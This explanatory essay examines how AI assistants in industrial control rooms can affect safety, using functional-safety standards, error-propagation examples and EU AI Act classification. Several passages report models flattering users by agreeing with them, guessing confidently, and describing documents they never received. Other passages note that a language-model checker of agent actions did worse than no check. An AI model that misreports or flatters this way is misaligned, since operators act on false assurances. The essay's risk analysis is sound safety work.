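# When to give generative AI assistants a supporting role in safety-relevant operations, and when not

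## Operators, assistants and safety functions

Power stations, chemical works, electricity grids and emergency lines are run from control rooms, where a few people watch a process on screens and step in when something goes wrong. The firms that equip these rooms have begun to offer conversational assistants that answer questions, summarise records or draft text. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Digital Refining's *Honeywell unveils innovative AI assistant for industrial operators* (2025) reports that Honeywell, a maker of industrial control systems, announced an assistant in February 2025 that takes questions in ordinary language. Chemical Engineering's *The expanding role of AI in process operations* reports that staff at a Celanese chemical plant in Texas can question plant and process data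 in much the same way. Some suppliers also promise advice on faults. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes systems that suggest the likely root cause and recommend what to do about it.

An operating company that is offered an AI assistant has to decide whether to allow it in the control room and, if so, for which jobs. Even if the assistant only reads documents and writes text, it can affect the plant through the person who acts on what it writes. Suppliers usually overlook this when they call the assistant "not safety-critical" on the grounds, accurate in themselves, that it has no connection to the controls.

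### What the operator does, and what protects the plant

An operator is the person responsible for running or supervising a process in real time, for example from the control room of a chemical plant where a heated reactor feeds a distillation column. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant of this kind with eight automatic control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of pumps (one running and one on standby in each pair), and 11 separate protective functions.

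The control loops hold temperatures, flows and levels at their set values without help as long as the plant stays near the conditions they were designed for. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) explains that outside those conditions the automation can do little except sound alarms and, as a last resort, trip the plant, or shut it down automatically. Before the trip comes, the operator has to work out what the alarms mean, find the likely cause and choose a remedy, which may be to start the standby for a failed pump or cut the throughput if a heat exchanger is deteriorating. This is the work an operator would most like help with. Letting the plant trip every time is not a safe alternative, because process accidents concentrate in start-ups and shutdowns. Alhazmi counts badly managed abnormal situations among the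 leading contributors to process-safety incidents.

The trip is an example of a safety function, a term from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people from machinery and plant. Part 4, quoted in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), defines a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state for the EUC", in respect of one specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the example of a hazardous event in which a washing machine's door opens while the drum is turning. In a chemical plant example from the ILO Encyclopaedia, a sensor detects a high temperature and a logic unit opens a valve to relieve the pressure. The EUC is the equipment under control, here the reactor, the column and their pumps and pipes. The EUC control system is a separate item, which *Functional Safety*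 defines as a system that responds to signals "from the process and/or an operator".

Some safety functions include what the operator thinks and does, as well as hardware. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), covers alarms that a company counts on to reduce the risk of a major accident. The safety function then consists of the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the valve or pump that the operator works. An operator who misunderstands the alarm can therefore make the function fail, just as a stuck valve can. If the company claims that the function reduces the risk by more than a factor of ten, meaning that it fails fewer than one in ten times the plant needs it, the whole chain counts as a safety instrumented system, the same class as an automatic trip.

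### Three kinds of role

A role is safety-critical if a wrong or missing output can lead to serious harm with no independent barrier in between. Suppose a storage tank at the plant has a high-level alarm but no automatic shut-off, and the company has replaced the printed alarm instructions with the assistant. When the alarm sounds, the operator asks the assistant which valve to close, it names the wrong one, and the tank overflows.

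In a non-safety-critical role, something independent of the assistant catches its errors or makes them harmless. For example, the assistant might draft the weekly note on tonnes produced. The official figure comes from the flow meters, so if the draft is wrong, someone only has to correct it.

The safety-relevant role lies between the two. It is outside the safety functions, but its output can affect safety indirectly through what people believe, record or do. For example, the night shift writes in the log that a level transmitter on the column has been reading below the true level, and the assistant's summary for the morning crew omits that line. A few hours later, the morning operator sees a low level, believes it and sends more liquid to a column that already has enough. An automatic trip may well prevent overfilling, but it may also be out of service for maintenance that day, which the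 log also mentioned.

(The wording needs some care, because the standard has a similar term with a different meaning. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide, uses "safety-related" for systems that perform safety functions, which a safety-relevant assistant does not.)

The middle category is difficult because no established routine covers it. A safety function has reliability targets, design rules and periodic tests, while a weekly production note needs only the care given to any office software. Lundteigen limits functional safety to systems that act in hazardous situations and expressly excludes "more indirect" ones. She puts alarm response procedures and emergency plans under organisational safety, which depends on people and their training. A log summary probably belongs there too, but few plants have probably measured how often their summaries omit important entries.

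The category also depends on conditions outside the assistant. Explaining an alarm is safety-relevant if an automatic trip backs up the operator. The same explanation from the same software is safety-critical if the operator has no other source for it and the operator's response is the last protection. A supplier cannot know which case applies at a given plant. "Not safety-critical" can therefore describe a role in a particular control room, but hardly a product, however official schemes classify it.

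### How an assistant produces an answer

An operator types, "Feed pump has tripped, how do I start the standby?" The software puts the question in a prompt, the full text the model receives, together with standing instructions about how to answer. In a step called retrieval, it then searches a collection of plant documents for passages that resemble the question and copies the best few into the prompt. The model answers using the whole prompt, and the software attaches references to the passages.

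How well retrieval works depends a good deal on how well the documents are maintained. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned assistant for operators of a particle detector at CERN. Experts would give each document a type and a period of validity, and would retire or mark procedures that a newer version has replaced. Operators would see each passage's identifier, version and timestamp beside the answer. The design is sensible, but the proposal includes no evidence of how the assistant would perform in service.

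The model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The retrieved passages make a correct continuation more likely but do not guarantee it. If the search misses the right procedure, the model can still write fluent instructions. A reference shows only that the software found a certain passage, so the operator has to open the document to check whether the answer follows from it.

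A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces, such as a pressure limit that appears nowhere in the manual. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to training and grading. If training gives a model no way to distinguish true statements from similar-looking false ones, it will produce some false ones for statistical reasons alone. Most tests that developers use to compare models make the problem worse by rewarding guesses. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, more than admitting ignorance.

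*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations for hallucination. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. Even if the proof is sound, it does not show how often errors will occur when operators ask about their own plant's pumps. The second is that models are later trained on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This seems more troubling for a control room, because such training favours agreeing with an operator who types "that transmitter is playing up again, isn't it?" The SHS paper also cites evidence that larger models have some usable signal of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which operators seldom ask.

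An assistant can also give different answers to the same question. The simplest reason is deliberate randomness. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the software picks each token by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most likely token, so the answer should never change.

In practice, the same prompt sometimes produces different answers, because computers round numbers and the order of addition then matters. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Suppliers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order of the sums. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the effect as a difference in the last bit, which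 is enough to swap two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the text that follows may then be completely different. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch. But users do not choose the batch, so the answer an operator gets may depend on what other users are asking at that moment.

An assistant's answers may also change over time because cloud providers may replace the model without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists this among the sources of variation. After such a replacement, a test that the assistant passed in spring may be poor evidence of how it will answer in autumn.

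Engineers can fix much of this. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes systems that produce identical output on every run, and a company that hosts the model on its own isolated network, as Mermer and colleagues intend, decides when the model changes. But a repeatable system also repeats its wrong answers, so asking the assistant a second time is not an independent check. An independent check requires a source or a person that does not rely on the assistant.

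### Answering and acting

An assistant's output goes to a person, while an agent's output goes to other software that carries it out. The two can be quite similar in practice, as the CERN proposal shows. The first version is allowed only to read measurements, alarm histories and documents. A later version is meant to offer "Quick Commands", which are buttons for pre-approved procedures such as resetting a group of circuit boards. The assistant would propose a command, the operator would confirm it, and a separate program would check the state of the equipment before the command ran.

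Alhazmi let a language model supervise the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The model could adjust set values within limits and activate prepared protections, but had no direct access to valves. The plant stayed within its hard limits in all 39 runs, compared with 24 under the basic control loops alone. A conventional controller that experts had engineered for that plant did equally well.

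How the model's proposed actions are checked matters a great deal in these experiments. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios with several models. With the smallest model, the plant stopped 13 times when nothing checked the actions, seven times when fixed rules did, and 15 times when a language model did.

By comparison, the assistant that only answers questions looks a little less safe. A program checks the agent's proposals before they reach the plant, but the assistant's answers go straight to an operator, who may be dealing with several other alarms and is subject to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence.

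### Six roles in one control room

In the chemical plant, the assistant on offer can read the manuals and shift logs but cannot send commands. The company has to judge six possible roles for the assistant.

| Role | What it delivers | What an error might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Searching procedures | The passage that covers a task | The instructions for a different pump, or last year's version |
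| Summarising the shift log | A page to read at handover | No mention of the transmitter that reads low |
| Drafting a work permit | A form that authorises a repair, for a person to sign | A valve missing from the list of those to close first |
| Explaining an alarm | A likely cause | A faulty sensor gets the blame when the cooling has failed |
| Recommending a response | A next step | A step that brings the trip closer |
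| Sending a command | A change in the plant itself | The wrong set value |

The assistant cannot currently perform the sixth role. We list it because an upgrade could change that, and because it is the only role that everybody recognises as dangerous. The first three roles also affect safety, although they look like clerical work. For example, a fitter who opens a pump relies on the permit listing every valve.

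Explaining an alarm correctly is difficult. Alhazmi's best-scoring model named the right fault in about 85 percent of the runs, choosing from a list of twelve diagnoses. But a run counted as correct if the model was right any of the times the software called on it. An operator who asks only once, in the middle of an upset, may get one of the earlier wrong explanations.

In four of the scenarios that Vyas and Mercangöz studied, the column's condenser had lost cooling, and none of the single actions they evaluated gave a feasible recovery. When an operator asks for the one step that will save the run, the assistant should say that there may not be one. If Kalai and colleagues are right that the usual grading rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, the assistant is likely to suggest something anyway.

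## How an assistant's mistake can reach the physical process

Suppose the chemical plant replaced its standby feed pump but left the old pump's start-up procedure in the document collection. Before the new pump starts, someone has to open a valve that sends cooling liquid to the shaft seal. The old pump had no such valve, so its procedure doesn't include this step. The assistant cannot operate either pump, so the old procedure can cause harm only if the assistant retrieves it and repeats the error in its answer, and the operator then believes the answer and acts on it.

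### From the document to the plant

This error is easiest to stop in the document collection, where a clerk could withdraw the old procedure on the day the new pump goes into service. If nobody does, the next chance to stop it is during retrieval. When the operator asks how to start the standby pump, the old procedure may match the question better than the new one, for instance if the new one refers to the pump only by its tag number. Validity dates and version numbers like those in the CERN proposal would help the software or the operator reject the old procedure.

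Retrieval can also fail without any message to the user. In a personal blog post, *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, Hetzscholdt (2026) cites OpenAI's own tests, in which its o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7 percent of the time. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Software that lists the files it has opened would help with any model.

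Even when the prompt contains the right passage, the model may leave out the valve step when it condenses ten steps into six. The operator then takes the six steps to be complete, unless someone in the room remembers the training on the new pump. Memory is a weak defence because people tend to ask about equipment they seldom use. Showing the procedure word for word prevents this omission.

The operator then presses "start". An interlock, a device that blocks an action until certain conditions hold, could keep the pump from running without flow to the seal. If the plant has none, the seal runs dry and may leak flammable liquid. Gas detectors and a remote shut-off valve may still keep the leak from becoming a fire.

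When judging the assistant's role, the interlock matters more than the version number because it works whatever the operator believes. The version number helps only if the operator looks at it. A supplier is mostly limited to improving the documents, the retrieval and the text. The interlock and the gas detectors are part of the plant, and the supplier may not know whether they exist.

### Five routes

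**Wrong advice followed at once.** The pump is an example of this route. The danger depends largely on whether the operator can undo the action. If the assistant blames a faulty sensor for a high reactor temperature and the operator keeps feeding the reactor, the readings on the other thermometers keep rising, and in a slow process the operator may have time to correct the mistake. The pump's seal, by contrast, does not recover once it has run dry. The check therefore has to come before any irreversible step, and an automatic trip has to cover the cases where the operator discovers the mistake too late.

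**A warning left out of a summary.** In the handover example, the assistant's summary omitted the line about the level transmitter that reads low. Every sentence in such a summary can be true, so a reader who checks each one will find nothing wrong. To find the omission, the reader has to read the log, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Some evidence suggests that omissions are the more common fault. Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (2026) reports on an audit by Ontario's auditor general of 20 suppliers of AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into notes. In tests on two simulated conversations, 17 suppliers' products missed key details about mental health, 12 recorded something incorrectly and nine invented something. These are counts of suppliers rather than error rates, and results from medical consultations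 may not apply to shift logs. A plant can reduce this risk by not relying on the AI summary for the most important items. It can take the list of bypassed trips and suspect instruments directly from its own systems and show it in full, and the outgoing operator can go through it aloud with the incoming one.

**A later shift may trust a wrong record.** A technician says that he will recalibrate the level transmitter tomorrow. The assistant drafts a log entry saying that he has already done it, and a tired operator approves the entry. The next shift then trusts a reading that it would otherwise have doubted. If the assistant also searches the logs, it can cite its own false entry as evidence when someone later asks whether the transmitter is reliable.

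AI-generated errors have entered operational records, although the best-documented cases come from police and military work rather than process plants. In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England sent a report about visiting football fans to a safety advisory group, a local body that advises on public events. The report cited a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. According to the official letter on the affair, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), an interviewee traced the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it.

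The group had decided to ban the visiting fans eight days before it received the report, so the invented match did not cause the ban, and Cooke lists seven other inaccuracies without attributing any to AI. But the group intended to use the report to reconsider the whole question. The source of the false statement was also hard to establish. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that the chief constable first told members of Parliament that the error came from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI. He corrected this in January, nearly twelve weeks after the date of the report. A plant that does not mark AI-generated entries could have the same difficulty after an incident.

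The other case came closer to physical harm, but the evidence for it is weaker. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report of nuclear weapons components aboard a Chinese ship, which circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst had given a chatbot classified intelligence and details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as an intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely and stopped the operation. The story rests on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. If it is accurate, everyone who received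 the report before officials took that closer look had little reason to suspect that it was based on a chatbot's guess, because it was in the usual format.

By contrast, an officer in Heber City, Utah, easily spotted the error in an AI-drafted police report that said a colleague had turned into a frog, and removed the passage before filing the report. Sims explains in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer turning into a frog* that the software had picked up background sound from a Disney film. Most people would notice an error like that, but a log entry showing that a transmitter was recalibrated a day early is harder to catch because it looks like any other entry.

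**A drafted procedure or permit with a faulty step.** The assistant drafts a permit to open the feed pump for repair and leaves one valve off the list of those to close. A supervisor signs it, and the fitter unbolts a pump that still has liquid under pressure behind it. The signature helps only if the supervisor compared the list with something else, such as the piping drawing or the pipes themselves. A fitter who tests for pressure before loosening the last bolts has a check that does not depend on the paperwork at all. A procedure differs from a permit in that people use it again and again, so one missing step can put many crews at risk. (Whether generated paperwork of this kind bears on safety is also in dispute at nuclear plants, as a later section describes.)

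**Attention drawn away from the displays.** An operator may not notice the level in the column climbing while reading a four-paragraph answer from the assistant. Tests of the assistant's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the answer is correct. The remaining defences are the alarm, a colleague watching the screens and, if both fail, the trip.

### Latent errors

Omitted warnings, wrong records and faulty procedures can all remain in the plant for weeks before anything happens. The standard account of such delays, psychologist James Reason's *Human error* (2000), compares the defences of a hazardous system to slices of Swiss cheese. The slices include alarms, automatic shutdowns, control room operators and written procedures. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually requires the holes in many slices to line up for a moment.

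Reason gives two causes for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and usually have short-lived effects. Latent conditions are weaknesses built in by designers, managers and procedure writers, often through decisions that looked reasonable at the time. They can lie dormant for years until an active failure and a local trigger complete the path. (Reason's earlier book calls them "latent failures", as Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues note.) A latent error in this sense is a mistake already in place whose effect depends on circumstances that have not yet arisen.

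The transmitter that reads low fits this account well. The line missing from the summary does no damage while the overfill trip is working, but when technicians take the trip out of service, the two gaps coincide. So a manager checking whether a barrier backs up a log entry has to ask whether that barrier will be working when someone relies on the entry, which may be months after the assistant drafted it.

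An assistant also changes who creates latent conditions. In Reason's account, they come from people some distance from the controls, who usually have time and reviewers. An operator who has the assistant draft a quick procedure at three in the morning is doing a procedure writer's job without either. However, Reason points out that people can find and fix latent conditions before an accident, which is seldom possible with active failures. For example, a supervisor could compare a sample of last month's generated log entries with the maintenance records, but there is no time for such a check when an operator follows the assistant's advice within a minute.

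### How many errors get through

A company can make a rough estimate of the errors that nothing stops by multiplying four numbers:

uncaught harmful errors a year = uses × error rate × (1 − share caught) × share with no later barrier

The following figures are illustrative. If operators use the assistant 10,000 times a year and 2 percent of its outputs contain a potentially harmful error, there are 200 such errors. If the operators catch 90 percent, 20 get past them. If 5 percent of those have no later barrier, one error a year reaches the plant with nothing in the way. If the operators catch only 60 percent, 80 errors get past them and four reach the plant. The assistant is exactly as accurate as before. (The reasons why the share caught may fall are the subject of a later section.)

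The 2 percent error rate is probably not pessimistic. AlixPartners' *Why AI Is Still Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the best models had error rates of 3 to 14 percent when working from supplied documents. Not every benchmark error would matter in a control room, but if they all did, the same calculation with 90 percent caught would give between 1.5 and 7 uncaught errors a year.

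The formula's most serious weakness is that it treats the four numbers as unrelated. In a real plant, errors, missed checks and missing barriers tend to occur together. Suppose the 5 percent of uses with no later barrier all fall during start-ups and upsets, when trips may be bypassed and the operator is busiest. The operator catches 52 percent of errors during those periods and 92 percent the rest of the time. The average is still 90 percent, so a yearly report would show nothing unusual. But ten of the 200 errors now occur when there is no later barrier, and the operator misses 4.8 of them, so the figure is almost five a year instead of one. If the assistant is also wrong twice as often during those periods, because the questions are more unusual, the figure is nearly ten.

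Errors are correlated with each other too. The 200 errors might be 200 different mistakes, or they might be the old pump procedure 200 times. The yearly average could be the same, but in the second case the plant may see nothing for a year and then several failures in a month, after one operator has assured the others that the answer is right. (It is also the easier case to fix, since withdrawing one document removes all 200.)

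For records, the number of uncorrected errors matters as well as the number made. If 20 wrong log entries a year escape notice and each remains for six months, about ten are in the log on any given day, where someone may rely on them. The formula doesn't account for this. It also leaves out distraction, which can cause harm without a wrong output, and it counts a small spill the same as an explosion. Nor does it include the mistakes the assistant prevents. Operators who search paper binders under pressure also find the wrong page, and a fair comparison would need their error rate, which few plants are likely to have.

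### When the check depends on the assistant

Adding a second check is an obvious way to lower the result. If 20 faulty permits a year get past the supervisor and an independent reviewer catches 90 percent of them, two remain. Suppose the company instead saves money by having the assistant review the permits it drafted. The assistant retrieves the same outdated drawing and is likely to miss the same valve. If it catches only a fifth of the faults (again an illustrative figure), 16 remain, although each form now shows two reviews. In the simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, a language model that checked another model's actions did slightly worse than no check. A model from a different supplier might catch wording errors, but if its prompt contains the same drawing, it is unlikely to notice that the drawing is outdated.

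Human reviewers can also lose their independence in a less obvious way, by reading the assistant's draft before thinking about the problem themselves. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this mathematically for safety engineering, where engineers try to list everything that could go wrong with a design. The "shadow" is the set of hazards that the engineer would have considered without the draft but now does not. The model measures the quality of the finished analysis as the share of all safety-critical issues it contains.

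Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of the issues and the AI finds 65 percent. When the AI drafts and the engineer reviews, four effects reduce the engineer's ability to find what the draft missed:

- The draft sets the frame, so the engineer considers only 80 percent of the possible failures.
- Checking what is on the page takes 70 percent of the effort, which leaves 30 percent for looking further.
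- The engineer keeps only 70 percent of the findings that the AI did not also make, out of self-doubt.
- Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes cut the time for the work by 40 percent.

The model multiplies these effects, and 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 is about 0.10. The engineer's chance of finding an issue that the AI missed therefore falls from the usual 85 percent to just under 9 percent. Because the AI's draft misses 35 percent of issues, the engineer adds only about three percentage points to the 65 percent the AI found. Together they find 68 percent of issues, fewer than the 85 percent the engineer would find alone.

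Siddique compares this arrangement with three others.

| Arrangement | Issues found | Assumptions behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% | One reviewer with 40 percent less time |
| People and AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% | Three analysts with full time |
| AI only formats and cross-references | 84% | One engineer with full time, and few safety questions that slip into the clerical part |
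| Engineer works first, then AI looks for gaps | 90% | One engineer with full time, who accepts 70 percent of the AI's valid additions |

Siddique calls these results performance bounds, but they are averages that follow from the assumed probabilities, and the assumptions in the right-hand column favour some arrangements over others. With one analyst instead of three, the formula for separate work gives 84 percent, slightly less than the engineer alone. The 90 percent for working first assumes no time cut, although by the paper's own definitions a cut would affect that arrangement too. With the same 40 percent cut, the formula gives about 67 percent, no better than reviewing a draft. Without a cut to either arrangement, working first gives 90 percent and reviewing a draft gives 70 percent. Within this model, working first therefore has a large advantage only if managers leave the engineer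 the time to do it.

The paper also calculates what share of the issues the AI must find before reviewing its draft is no worse than working alone. Siddique gives the threshold as 74 percent, but the printed formula and values yield 84 percent, nearly the engineer's own rate. The assumption that reviewers keep only one-tenth of their usual ability is more uncertain. With an AI that finds 65 percent of the issues, the reviewed draft matches the engineer's own work once reviewers keep about two-thirds of their usual ability. Nobody has measured where real reviewers fall between a tenth and two-thirds. Siddique states that the values are illustrative, describes the lack of a method for measuring them as an open problem, and calls for controlled studies.

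The evidence the paper cites makes the effect plausible but does not establish its size. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. In another study, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed in a hazard analysis. That was an older model, and the number of corrections does not show how many hazards both the model and the experts missed.

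The model also assumes that reviewers keep every real issue the AI found, and it does not count false entries, so it applies better to a permit that omits a valve than to a procedure with a wrong step. It describes engineers who have days to spend on an analysis, which makes it a safer guide for drafting permits and procedures than for handling an alarm.

In the formula for separate work, Siddique assumes that 12 percent of issues lie in a blind spot common to everyone involved, so the result can never exceed 88 percent, however many analysts take part. When an assistant reviews its own drafts using the same documents, the two passes presumably share a much larger blind spot.

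For the feed pump permit, having the engineer work first takes little extra effort. The supervisor lists the valves from the piping drawing before opening the assistant's draft, and then compares the two lists. The comparison shows any valve that is on one list but missing from the other, whether the supervisor or the assistant left it out.

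## How laws and safety standards draw the line

A supervisor who lists the valves from the piping drawing before reading the assistant's draft has an independent check on it. Some official tests are based on whether such a check exists. Others are based on what the supplier intended the software for, or how close the software comes to the systems that protect the plant.

Five of these tests are useful for judging a control room assistant. Two of them, from an international technical report and guidance by nine government agencies, deal directly with industrial plant. The third, from the European Union's AI Act, covers only some control rooms. The last two come from aviation and medicine and do not bind a chemical plant, but both address software that advises a trained person.

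### ISO/IEC TR 5469: indirect effect or none

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, is a technical report, so it describes methods but imposes no requirements. It sorts uses of AI into six usage levels by their relation to a safety function. The definitions come from an Indian edition with identical text, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The right-hand column below applies them to the chemical plant.

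| Level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A model that decides when to trip the reactor |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that looks for faults in the trip's sensors |
| B1 | Only in the development of the safety system, for a function that can then decide automatically | A tool that writes the trip's logic |
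| B2 | Only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases for the trip |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model that advises operators how hard to run the column |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A model that drafts the weekly production note on a separate network |

For an assistant that only answers questions, the choice is usually between Levels C and D. Level C applies if the AI "can have an indirect impact on the function". Level D requires "no impact on the safety function due to sufficient segregation and behaviour control". The report's example of segregation is a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a program away from other software.

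The example given for level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often the plant needs the safety function. Suppose the column's overfill trip fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the level rises that far once every two years, the column overfills about once in 200 years. If the assistant's poor explanations of alarms lead operators to let the level rise that far twice a year, the column overfills about once in 50 years, even though the trip is just as reliable as before and the assistant has never acted on it.

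The choice of usage level has large practical consequences because TR 5469 combines it with a technology class. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods. For class III, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set of methods when TR 5469 was published. Deep learning models, which include language models, are likely to fall into class II or III. Suppliers therefore have good reason to prefer level D to level C. At level D, the existing approach to risk reduction is enough for every class. At level C, a class II model must meet extra requirements, and a class III model has no recognised route to acceptance. Level D also allows models that keep learning in service, which level C excludes.

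Two readers could easily assign different levels to the system that Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) describe in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. It helps operators who supervise the refuelling of ships with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the system estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, forecasts how the gas will spread, and shows operators a map with confidence bounds. An emergency shutdown acts automatically once the hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration that can burn. Flehmig and colleagues put their system at level D because the shutdown runs on conventional logic and does not depend on the forecast.

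But the system is supposed to lower the demand rate by letting operators act before the shutdown has to. A forecast that wrongly reassured them would raise that rate, which is level C by the report's own example. Flehmig and colleagues could answer that a bad forecast has no impact on the function itself, because the shutdown still works. On that reading, though, the example for level C would make no sense, because a change in the demand rate never alters the function itself.

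The design also lets the forecast and the shutdown use the same sensor readings. If a sensor reads low, the shutdown may fail to act and the operator may see a reassuring forecast. Both layers then fail together, even though their software is properly separated.

TR 5469 does not settle how to classify AI that affects safety through a person's decisions. It suggests giving human supervisors an aid, such as a simulator that answers "what if" questions, and puts this aid at "Usage Level C or D" without choosing between them. It also warns that a human in the loop sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. For example, a driver who has not noticed ice on the road may take over from an automatic car that is driving cautiously.

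On a plain reading, the shift log summary belongs at level C, because it can affect what the morning operator believes about the level transmitter even if a network boundary keeps the assistant away from the trip's software. The alarm explanation may be closer to the safety function, since under HSE's guidance on alarms the operator's response can be part of that function. An assistant that explains such an alarm is arguably inside the function, much like the diagnostic software at level A2, although the definition of A2 refers to AI within an electronic system, not to advice on a separate screen.

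IEC 61508 ranks three ways to reduce risk: safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users. The ISO/IEC report covers only the second and states that it provides no methodology for AI in the other two. A procedure that an assistant retrieves for an operator looks very much like information for users. A company can therefore use the report's levels to describe its assistant, but the report provides no procedure for showing that the assistant's answers are good enough.

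The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, may not close this gap. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The page lists AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions, but not information for operators. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft and knew of no finished standard on the subject.

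### The EU AI Act: purpose or consequence

Most of the duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into that category. The first covers AI that is a product, or the safety component of a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III.

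As adopted in 2024, Annex III includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on this list. The same assistant could therefore be high-risk in a gas network's control room but not in a chemical plant, even if a mistake in the plant would do more harm. In the plant, it could be high-risk only through the product route, for example if a manufacturer sold it as a safety component of pressure equipment. A separate entry, which does not mention safety components, covers AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending help.

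Under the 2024 text, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. A log summary has no safety function, but one that fails to mention a faulty transmitter may well contribute to an overfill. The second condition alone could therefore cover a lot of office software in a control room.

For critical infrastructure, recital 55 suggests a narrower reading. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, and whose failure might directly lead to danger. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The word "directly" probably excludes the log summary. It is less clear whether it excludes the alarm explanation, which acts through the operator but perhaps within a minute. For the product route,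 the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) likewise tie high-risk status to the system's "safety relevance" and are meant to spare low-risk products unnecessary burdens.

Even a system on the Annex III list can escape the high-risk category through Article 6(3). The exception is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It covers four kinds of work:

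- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improving the result of something a person has already completed
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment or influencing it unless a person properly reviews the result
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make

Recital 53 gives indexing, searching and translating files as examples of preparatory work. Using an assistant to search procedures therefore fits the exception well, and using it to summarise the log probably does too. But preparatory work can decide the outcome. If the summary omits the transmitter, that omission makes the operator's later decision wrong. A supplier could argue that the exception applies because the task is preparatory, while an inspector could argue that it does not because the summary materially influences the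 decision. The exception does not apply to the product route, so it does not cover a safety component of pressure equipment.

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which under the Act is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider can therefore influence the classification by how it describes the product. Article 25 limits this influence by giving the provider's duties to a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

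The Commission's guidelines should eventually make some of these cases clearer, because they include examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. The consultation ends on 23 July, and the final text is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge.

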